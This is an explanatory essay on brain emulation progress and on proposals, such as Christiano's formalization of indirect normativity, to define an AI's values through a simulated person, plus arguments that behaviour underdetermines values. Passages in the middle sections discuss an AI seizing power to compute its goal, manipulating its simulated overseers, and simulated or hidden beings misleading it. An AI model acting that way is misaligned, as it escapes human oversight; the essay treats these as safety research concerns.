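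### From tissue to program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a plan based on a workshop they held in Oxford the year before. With some details from more recent work, it goes like this:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so the owner has to be dead.
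2. **Reconstruct.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
3. **Assign dynamics.** Each neuron and synapse gets equations for how it responds to signals.
4. **Run.** A computer updates all the parts in tiny time steps, while a simulated body and surroundings provide sensations and respond to movements.
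5. **Validate.** Researchers compare the copy with the original. They could train an animal before scanning it, for example, and check whether the copy remembers the training.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of brain responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Emulation mostly needs the first kind of knowledge, much as a universal Turing machine can run any rule table without anyone knowing what the table is for. They say some understanding is still necessary, because somebody has to decide which data matter. They also assume that brain activity is computable, or that any uncomputable part has no effect on behaviour, so they don't need step 2 of the argument from computability.

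The third stage of the plan is the hardest. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene complains that the white paper behind the 2008 plan was almost entirely about scanning structure. It did not explicitly address system identification, the engineering term for working out how an unknown "black box" turns its inputs into outputs. The later work on worms and flies suggests he was right to worry.

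### How much detail?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a program might represent a brain, from a few hundred modules that process information (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). Higher-numbered levels need far more computing power but less understanding of the brain, since the basic physics is well known. The table gives their 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, and two estimates of the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy a fast enough machine. The first year assumes that prices keep falling as they had for supercomputers, and the second as they had for ordinary computers.

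| Level | What the program keeps track of | Calculations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | when each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | also concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 10 | individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most people thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Nobody knew which, and level 6 would take ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

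The estimates are now mostly of historical interest, because the main thing missing is data about what to put in the model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, roughly a tenth of what the 2008 figures imply. A single modern graphics chip is fast enough for that, though its memory is several times too small. Research groups have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons and wiring that wasn't copied from a real brain.

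### A worm and a fly

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986 after fifteen years of work, and have since mapped around ten more. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its signals went only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not sense the results of its own movements. BAAIWorm (2024) added signals from the body back to the neurons. It has detailed models of 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Its developers could not get the strengths of the connections from the wiring diagram, so they adjusted them until the simulated activity resembled recordings from living worms.

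A 2023 experiment showed another gap in the diagram. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, which can reach other neurons without a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, and no program yet reproduces everything this worm does, forty years after the first connectome.

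The fruit fly has given better results, which is surprising given that its brain has about 140,000 neurons. A complete connectome of a female fly's brain came out in 2024, after 33 person-years of manual checking. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a running model with very few additions. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they reach a threshold. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses in it, multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. The team set this constant so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. When they compared 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, 91 per cent were correct.

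This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain a lot of simple behaviour. But feeding and grooming were already among the best understood fly behaviours, and the model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a connectome leaves out, including the actual strength of each synapse, the delay in crossing it, and the electrical properties of each neuron.

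In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu also works, connected his model to a simulated body. The simulated fly follows a taste trail, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a handful of neurons steer the body, and that the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects it. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The simulated visual system is "decorative", in that it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Real flies prefer cooler places when they are hungry and warmer ones when they are full, so a copy that is never hungry would get even a fly's preferences wrong.

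A convincing video may therefore depend little on the simulated brain in it. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, another group used a network based on a worm's connectome to control a fly's body. In September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome that includes the nerve cord, hobbyists posted videos of simulated fly brains playing video games. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. Some other projects involved so much training around the connectome that the connectome itself was "beside the point".

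Anyone who claims to have copied Stewart should have to pass the same kind of test. Besides banning the films he banned, the program should rule correctly on films its makers never used to adjust it. It should also do worse when they replace his wiring with somebody else's.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which does what members of the species typically do, from an individual emulation, which resembles one brain more than any other. Shiu's model used the wiring of one dead fly to predict how other flies would behave, so its success was species-generic. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left. A generic human emulation might disagree with Stewart about films as often as a stranger would.

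### Mice and people

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this way is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons have been fully checked. The mouse map does not include the eyes, muscles or rest of the brain, so there is no behaviour to test a model of it against.

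Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the reconstruction another $7–21 billion. The checking estimate may already be out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods make far fewer errors, so checking a cubic millimetre now costs about as much as photographing it. The startup Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

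Cheaper mapping would not solve Koene's problem. Researchers have to record neurons in a living animal to find out how they behave, and the best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain. Physical limits may prevent anyone from recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then to apply those rules to a scan of a larger brain. A human emulation may depend on this method, which nobody has yet shown to work, even in the worm.

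### Is there a clean layer to copy?

We can copy a program from one computer to another without copying any electrons. Engineers design processors with the voltages for 0 and 1 far enough apart that small physical differences don't affect the result. Nobody designed the brain this way. According to a 2009 essay in The New Atlantis, we don't know which of the brain's physical details a simulation can leave out. The errors from leaving details out might cancel out, or they might add up to very different behaviour, as they can in a computer whose processor makes small but regular mistakes.

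Sandberg and Bostrom agree that emulating a brain requires "scale separation", meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at smaller scales. Physicists can predict a laser beam without following each atom because lasers have this property, which turbulent water lacks. They admit that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change what an animal decides, and that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no level at which the smaller details can be ignored.

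The usual reply, which came up on LessWrong, is that thinking already works despite the brain's own noise. Accepting this means giving up on exact prediction. Three connected neurons can produce chaos, so a copy of Stewart would soon think different thoughts from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation should count as successful if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. It would then behave in a way the original might have.

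A copy of a brain can be good enough without reproducing the brain's exact noise, though it may need noise of the same kind. A program that estimates π shows why. It picks a million random points in a square, counts the fraction that fall inside a quarter-circle drawn from one corner, and multiplies by four. One run might give 3.140 and another 3.143. Reproducing the first result exactly would require the same random numbers, but other random numbers will also give a result close to π. If we instead replaced every random number with the average, all the points would be in the middle of the square, and the program would give 4.

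The reply covers only random details, and the worm's neuropeptides are not random. They carry particular signals between particular cells, so a model without them is wrong in the same direction every time. If something similar affected how easily Stewart felt disgust, leaving it out would shift the model's verdicts on thousands of films. Fixing this would mean adding the missing chemistry, which moves the model from level 4 towards level 6 or beyond. The neuropeptides therefore show that a wiring diagram alone leaves out too much, but they don't rule out a more detailed level that would work. Researchers can look for that level by adding details to a model of a small animal until further details stop improving its predictions.

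### One man's verdicts

If all this succeeds, and a program reproduces Stewart as he was shortly before his death, it would give his verdicts but also have his prejudices, lapses of memory and bad moods. It would also need suitable input. Sandberg and Bostrom think that simulating a body and convincing surroundings would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the brain. Company may be harder to provide. Stewart reached his legal opinions after hearing lawyers and arguing with eight other judges, and a copy alone in a virtual room might come to judge quite differently.

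The copy's great advantage over the man is that we could return it to a saved state. We could show it the same borderline film a thousand times, with fresh noise each time, and measure its chance of banning the film to within about three percentage points. We could also move the opera to the seedy cinema and change nothing else. The copy could supply the 70 million examples that Stewart could never have given. At a minute for each written description, a thousand copies would finish in about seven weeks, and none would get tired if we reset them after every verdict. But the copies might be conscious, so it might be wrong to treat them this way.

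None of these verdicts would come with an explanation. The New Atlantis essay remarks that Newton would not necessarily have discovered his laws by perfectly simulating a falling apple. The copy also would not tell us which of its verdicts were mistakes, so some writers would define a person's values by what an idealised emulation would conclude, while others hope to read the values from the brain itself. If we asked the copy for a rule, it would presumably give Stewart's own answer, that he knew pornography when he saw it. We could experiment on the copy, as Shiu's group did when they silenced neurons in their model fly to find which ones it needed for feeding. That might show which parts of Stewart's brain made the difference between "ban" and "allow", but someone would still have to work out what those parts did before a scriptwriter could use the answer.

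## Can values be defined by pointing to a simulated person?

Nobody has an emulation of Justice Stewart, but we can still ask what one would conclude. Some writers want to define values as the answer to such a question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 plan for brain emulation, uses the term indirect normativity for specifying an AI's values by naming a process that would work them out, instead of listing them. For example, *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the paper's author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. This definition doesn't mention fairness, pleasure or anything else that people care about, so it can be short even if human values have no short description.

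Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an early version of this idea for the whole of humanity. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains it with an example. Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but we know that the diamond is in box B. To help Fred, we should give him box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known what we know. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster and were more like "the people we wished we were", and to act on the wishes that converge. If a religious traditionalist and a radical feminist would still disagree about a film under those conditions, the AI would have no shared wish to act on. Yudkowsky didn't regard the proposal as finished.

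### Christiano's definition

Phrases like "the people we wished we were" are a long way from mathematics. Paul Christiano tried to close the gap in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). His definition works roughly like this:

1. Collect detailed data about one person's brain and behaviour.
2. Of all the programs that fit the data, take the simplest. Call it H.
3. Imagine H connected to an ideal computer that can run any program, however long it takes.
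4. Let H think for as long as it likes. It can copy itself, simulate advisers and do centuries of philosophy.
5. H finally outputs a number, U. The AI's only goal is to make U as high as possible.

An AI can try to raise U even though mathematics has already fixed its value, because H can use its computer to simulate a world that contains the AI, watch what the AI does there, and choose U accordingly. The simulated AI makes the same decisions as the real one, so if the real AI treats people well, H will see that. Wei Dai compared this to a trade. The AI has power over our world but aims only to raise U, while the simulated people control U but can affect our world only through the AI. In a simpler version, which *Superintelligence 21* summarises from Bostrom's book, the simulated person reports what he values and the AI pursues that.

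U has a definite value even if nobody runs the computation that defines it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will ever count the primes below it, but there is exactly one right answer and we know a good deal about it. It must be less than half the limit, because 2 is the only even prime, and a standard theorem shows that roughly one in 10³⁰ of the numbers up to the limit is prime. Christiano hoped that an AI could reason about U in the same way, and conclude that torturing people would make U lower even if it couldn't calculate U.

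Christiano's definition is the strongest use anyone in the debate makes of the claim that brains are computable. Step 6 of the argument from computability requires somebody to find the program, but the definition requires little more than that the program exists. It specifies the program as "the simplest one that fits these data" and leaves the AI to learn about it. The definition does depend on the brain being computable, at least to a good approximation. If no program responds as Stewart would, the simplest program that fits his data will model somebody else.

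An AI might still decide to run the calculation, and one commenter worried that it would use up the universe doing so. Another thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for this purpose could also work out that H would want it done without hurting anyone. That is plausible only if the AI understands H quite well before it becomes powerful. Christiano did not think the definition was an adequate way to control an AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without restrictions.

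### Will the data pick out the right person?

Christiano argued in the discussion *What is paul-boxing?* that a person is easier to specify if small mistakes in a model of their mind lead to bad predictions, because observing the person will then quickly expose the wrong models. He was replying to the objection that minds are fragile, so a model with a small mistake in it might behave nothing like the original.

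The reply works for mistakes that show up in the data. But two programs can both match everything Stewart did in his life and still give different predictions of what he would do with an infinitely powerful computer, a situation nobody has ever observed. The definition relies on simplicity to choose between them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that choosing this way could be disastrous. The Solomonoff prior is a rule for making predictions from all the programs that fit the data, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If these beings realised that people elsewhere were basing important decisions on short programs, they could make their own universe's output match our data and then mislead us once we relied on it.

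This sounds far-fetched, and LessWrong writers disagree about it. One has argued that such programs would not make up most of the weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a partial shift towards Christiano's view. The earlier position was that if a sound method of prediction takes these beings seriously, then so should we, in which case they aren't really attacking the method. The dispute matters more here than it would for a weather forecast, which anyone can check the next day, because nobody can check what H would conclude after a thousand years.

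*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that decisions about what to put in the model are themselves value judgements. For example, hungry people are less charitable, which may be a reason to keep the model from ever getting hungry, but someone who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are. Christiano's rule partly avoids this problem, because the simplest program that fits the data will include hunger if hunger affects the data. But people would still have to choose whom to scan and what surroundings to give the simulated person. A model of the traditionalist might define quite different values from a model of the feminist. Using many people would be fairer, but it would require a rule for combining their conclusions, which is the problem that coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to solve.

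### Alone with unlimited power

One reader imagined kidnapping someone and making him spend the rest of his life in a box, deciding whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or resentful enough to give the wrong answer out of spite, and a perfect simulation of him would respond in the same way.

Christiano answered that H could use its unlimited computing power to make itself a very pleasant place to work, and then create company, either by copying itself or by reconstructing other people from simulations of worlds like Earth. The reader still objected that someone who can have anything might start by creating an attractive companion and never work on the question. Others pointed out that H would have to organise a whole society while keeping its own values from drifting, and that a decent person might refuse to simulate Earth's history because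 of the suffering in it.

Christiano himself raised the further problem that H would soon work out that it was in a hypothetical situation, which might change its mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Wei Dai added that if human values are largely selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to serve them instead of us.

He also worried that if the simulated people predict what the AI will do, the AI might use this to push them towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Another participant replied that H should take no input from the AI and should not run a copy of it before knowing how to do so safely, as with any other dangerous program. Wei Dai accepted this. But H has to study the AI at some point to set U, so the definition relies on one simulated person to solve a hard problem in AI safety without making a serious mistake.

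These replies show that the simulation could go well, but not that it would. Since the definition is precise, we could change the setting, for instance by starting with twenty friends and a library. Each change would define a different U, and we would have to use our present values to decide which setting was best.

### The same definition, hidden in a hash

Wei Dai's most instructive objection uses a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string of digits that a fixed procedure calculates from a file. Anyone who has the file can calculate its hash quickly, but the only known practical way to recover the file from its hash is to guess files and test them.

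Suppose we replace the brain data in Christiano's definition with their hash, made long enough that no two files share it. We then add an instruction at the beginning: "Go through every possible file until you find the one with this hash." The search would find the original brain data, so the new definition would pick out the same H, which outputs the same number U. The new definition is therefore exactly as precise as the old one, but the search is hopeless in practice. Even if the file had only 300 bits, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, and a brain scan would be enormously longer.

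With the original definition, we know that the data come from a human brain, so H is a model of a human being. Most people who thought about torture for a long time would condemn it, so an AI that tortures people will probably get a low U. An AI that has only the hashed definition can't take the first step in this reasoning, because the digits could just as well have come from a scan of a torturer or a recording of a rainstorm.

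The same is true of films. Hashes of Stewart's brain data and the feminist's would each define a verdict on every film, but someone who had only the two hashes couldn't tell which was which or predict a single verdict. The number of primes below an enormous limit is impossible to calculate but easy to reason about, whereas the hashed U is impossible even to reason about for anyone who doesn't know where the hash came from. A definition can therefore specify someone's values completely without helping anyone work out what they are.

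Christiano had suggested that an AI that couldn't reason about U by itself could use the models people have of one another, or ask us. Wei Dai replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and that we wouldn't know how to answer its questions, since we can't formally define "torture" either. He admitted he had no strong argument that an AI couldn't get such a model from the raw brain data, but he found it implausible given the computing power an AI was likely to have at first.

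This part of his objection is somewhat weaker now, because language models learn a great deal about people from ordinary text before anyone gives them a goal. If we told such a system that the hash came from a scan of a kind and sensible woman, it could make good guesses about her opinion of torture. But those guesses would be based on our description and on what its training text said about people, and the formula would add nothing to them.

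### Verdicts with no deadline

Step 4 lets H think for as long as it likes, which creates a problem even if everything else works. H might start a program that never halts and wait forever for the result, leaving U undefined. Christiano suggested that the ideal computer could cut off any program that ran for more than, say, a million years. But he ultimately wanted H to be able to run programs for any length of time, which rules out a fixed limit. A commenter proposed keeping the limit and adding an instruction that solves any halting problem in a single step. No Turing machine could carry out this instruction. The definition would still make sense, since nobody has to run it, but it would rely on hypercomputation to define human values.

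We could also define a person's values as the verdicts he eventually settles on. Mathematicians call a function *computable in the limit* if a machine can settle on each output in this way, revising its guess until it reaches the right one and never changes it again. The machine doesn't have to detect when this has happened. The halting problem is computable in the limit, although it isn't computable. An ordinary machine can use the same method as Copeland's accelerating machine, writing "no" at the start and changing it to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and always ends up right, but while it is still "no", we may be unable to tell whether it is final.

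Suppose a simulated Stewart allows a certain film unless and until a particular program halts, and then bans it for good. We can compute his verdict on any given day by running the simulation up to that day. But a general method for computing such final verdicts would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. The final verdicts are computable only in the limit. A less decisive Stewart might keep changing his mind forever and never reach a final verdict.

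The difficulty comes from the unlimited computer, not from the brain. A simulated brain with finite memory and no outside input must eventually repeat itself, so in principle we could find out whether it ever settles. If it can store unlimited notes, it may never repeat itself, and we can no longer be sure of finding out.

Step 2 raises the same issue if "simplest" means "shortest", because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A machine that runs all programs side by side and keeps the shortest match so far will eventually find H, but it may never be able to verify that H is the shortest.

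*Updating Utility Functions* has something like this as its aim. It seeks a way to give an AI a goal that starts as an indirect description and becomes fully explicit only "in the limit of infinite information". Until then, the AI has to act on its best guess. Alternatively, stopping the simulation after a fixed time makes the verdict computable again, but may cut H off just before it changes its mind. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that this replaces a question about right and wrong with one about how long to run a simulation, about which people have no intuitions. A reasonable compromise would be to allow enough time that we expect H's conclusions to have settled, although we cannot prove in general how long that is.

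### Why Christiano changed the proposal

Looking back on his 2012 post, Christiano distinguished two ideas in it. The first was to model a person as the simplest program that fits the observations, and he thought better methods had mostly replaced it. The second, which he considered more important, was to find out what someone would conclude in a favourable setting. He also recommended using any definition of a person only to support an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want". An AI with that instruction could later ask people what they wanted, so a slightly wrong model would do less harm.

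He also described an AI with no long-term goal. In the example that *Superintelligence 21* quotes, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a man called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and then takes the one with the highest rating. Arthur still has to predict a hypothetical verdict, but it is the verdict of an ordinary man thinking about one decision. Arthur is limited by what Hugh can recognise as good. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thought were best.

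Christiano changed the 2012 definition when he returned to indirect normativity. His main concern, which Wei Dai had raised, was that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that the hypothetical people would be very unlike real ones, and so might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. His new definition relies on the judgements of people who live in the real world under the protection of their AI. A person today can leave a judgement to someone in a possible future, who can leave it to someone later still. The AI would need to predict only ordinary people and the future of the world, and it would have to be good at predicting the future anyway to gain power.

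Wei Dai pointed out that the chain might lead to people in a very unlikely future, which the AI would have no reason to be good at predicting. Christiano hoped to keep everyone in the chain as similar as possible to people who will really exist. He admitted that he didn't know how to solve another problem. If people in a possible future realised that something in their past had gone badly wrong, they might keep quiet, because if they reported it, the AI would choose a different future and they would never exist.

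Leake and Persson still prefer a complete formula. Their *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* sets out a related plan in mathematical notation. In one reader's summary, an ideal reasoner models a long chain of copies of a competent and honourable person, and we then ask the model what goal an AI should have.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that all these schemes go wrong by handing the work to simulated people. In a comment on Christiano's proposal, its author compared it to building a city on the moon to work on global warming. The proposed alternative is to find out how people actually make choices, improve that decision procedure by its own standards, and give the result to an AI. The author regards the first task as a problem for neuroscience. This assumes that a good enough description of a brain would show which procedure its owner is following.

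## Does a complete description of a brain settle what its owner values?

If neuroscientists gave us the whole program of Justice Stewart's brain, we could predict any verdict he would have given. We would also need to know what he was trying to achieve to say which verdicts were mistakes, and the same program may be consistent with several different goals.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a simple example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent called H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), while somebody else controls a third button, X. H presses B(0) every turn until the other person presses X. H then switches to B(1), and another press of X makes it switch back. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's entire program, so the description of H is complete.

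Armstrong suggests three goals that H might have:

- R(0) counts presses of B(0). On this reading, X is like coercive brain surgery, which makes H work against its own aim.
- R(1) counts presses of B(1). H was under some constraint, such as an annoying social obligation, until X released it.
- R(2) counts presses of B(0) when X has been pressed an even number of times, and presses of B(1) otherwise. H always does what it wants, and X changes what it enjoys.

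Suppose H runs for 100 turns and somebody presses X after the sixtieth. H scores 60 on the first goal, 40 on the second and 100 on the third. We can't tell from these scores which goal is H's, because a low score could mean either that we have the wrong goal or that something stopped H from achieving it. We have the same problem with a man who stops going to seedy cinemas after a religious conversion. The conversion may have clouded his judgement, freed him from a habit he always disliked, or changed what he enjoys.

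One commenter objected that the framework doesn't apply to H, because a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and we don't think of pens as wanting anything. That is a reasonable view of H, but Armstrong replied that many of our unexamined values also shift under random influences that may or may not be relevant to them. The general version of his argument doesn't depend on H.

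### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner, which contains all the person's skill, biases and stupidity, turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into exactly that policy.

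Many pairs are compatible with Stewart's verdicts:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the verdict with the highest reward | 1 for the verdict he gives, 0 for the other | he does exactly what he wants |
| chooses the verdict with the lowest reward | −1 for the verdict he gives, 0 for the other | he always does the opposite of what he wants |
| ignores the rewards and gives his verdicts | 0 for everything | he wants nothing |
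| thinks as he really does, biases included | his real values | he pursues his values imperfectly |
| reverses every reward, then thinks as he really does | the reverse of his real values | he mostly works against what he wants |

All five pairs produce the same verdict on every film, so watching him for longer can't help us choose between them. Any reward function is compatible with his behaviour, because the planner in the third row doesn't use it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

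### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by shortest-program length, or Kolmogorov complexity. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any compatible pair. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy.
2. From the policy, another short program can build any of the first three pairs in the table.
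3. So each of those three pairs is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
4. Adding two minus signs to the fourth pair, the one we want, gives the fifth. So these two are about equally complex.

If the short programs in steps 1 and 2 take 1,000 bits and the pair we want takes a million bits, the pair that describes Stewart as a perfect maximiser takes at most 1,001,000 bits. The extra stays at 1,000 bits however complicated he is. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because the pair that describes Stewart as wanting nothing takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

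This shows that simplicity doesn't clearly exclude the wrong pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it even favours them, arguing that the right pair must contain a great deal of information about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair has to specify how much of each price was a mistake, but a pair that treats people as perfect maximisers doesn't, because a perfect maximiser makes no mistakes.

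A critic on LessWrong replied that the right pair might still be the simplest way to produce the policy. The critic added that physicists rely on simplicity even though the same trick works in physics, where we could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. The critic is right that the conjecture is unproved. But physicists want laws that predict new experiments, and Stewart's policy already includes every prediction about him.

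The minus signs are a problem even if the critic is right. Suppose the shortest program for Stewart gives each verdict a number and picks the verdict with the lowest one. If a lower number means he values the verdict more, he is rational, and if it means he values it less, he is perverse. The program is the same in both cases, so we can't use its length to tell which he is.

### Looking inside

The proof treats Stewart as a list of responses, but a description of his brain would also include the steps that lead to them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how those steps could help. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be in love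 with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

Her program could reveal which it is. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob to win.

This depends on knowing that a certain number in the program stands for her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that we can know an agent's whole algorithm without knowing which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. Labelling a part "tuna" wouldn't change how the algorithm runs. Even a clear label may not be enough, because if a chess program gives bishops an unusually high value, its goal might be to keep its bishops, or it might be to win, with the bishops' value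 set badly. One commenter asked what we should do if preferences are only our way of interpreting the algorithm and don't correspond to any part of it.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network could do this in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could look for the first without the second and then the second without the first. Although the researchers knew every connection, they couldn't tell which method the network used. They found 85 parts of it that could each do the whole job, and each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. More than one explanation remained even when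 they kept only the simplest.

Larger networks had even more interpretations, but networks trained on several tasks had fewer. A brain does many things with the same neurons, so it may be less ambiguous than these results suggest. An interpreter also needs rules about what counts as a fair translation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, someone who can translate a network's activity in any way they like can find any algorithm in any network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) says the field still has no precise definition of a valid interpretation.

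These studies were not about values, and rival interpretations of Stewart's brain might or might not agree about what he wanted. The philosopher Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of how people approximate rationality has a rival that fits the evidence equally well but divides the person into different parts. Something that counts as a value in one theory could then count as a mistake in another.

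### Assumptions about mistakes

People often agree about what somebody wants. Hardly anyone would say that the people in the pricing experiment wanted their spending to match their social security numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as an error. Programmers could write some of these down. Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. But in a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagree about which choice is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

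Existing methods for inferring goals from behaviour use much cruder assumptions. A common one is that people make random errors but choose better options more often. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if we assume only that a learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, we can discover its favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how it ranks the others. With the assumption about random errors, we can estimate the whole reward function. But people also make systematic errors, and this method would count some of those as preferences.

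*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows for one kind of systematic error. It assumes that a person's goal stays the same and only how many steps ahead they plan varies. That variation could explain why someone falls into a trap in a game, but not why Stewart might be harsher on films he saw when he was tired.

Economists face a version of the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis players. If we assume that a server cares only about winning the game, and add some further restrictions, we can infer from the player's serves how likely the player thinks each strategy is to succeed. But we can't infer both the goal and the beliefs from the serves alone.

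Another approach is to measure people's errors in tasks where we know the goal, such as driving without hitting obstacles. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several such studies. To use the results on Stewart's verdicts, we would have to assume that he makes similar errors when he judges films. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested a different solution, influencing people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes.

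Values may not even take the form of a reward for each separate case. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a theorem that some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable don't match any such reward function. Suppose a censor cares only about treating two similar films alike, so banning both or allowing both is acceptable, but banning just one is not. If each verdict has its own reward, both acceptable options must have a higher total than either unacceptable one. But the two acceptable options together contain the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones, so their combined totals are equal, and no choice of rewards can meet that requirement.

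### Values as what the brain likes

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) tries to identify where in the brain to look for values. He starts from cases where choices are a poor guide to values. In one experiment, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the treats from the other tray. Many three-year-olds pointed at the five, even though they understood the rule. If we went by their choices, we would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

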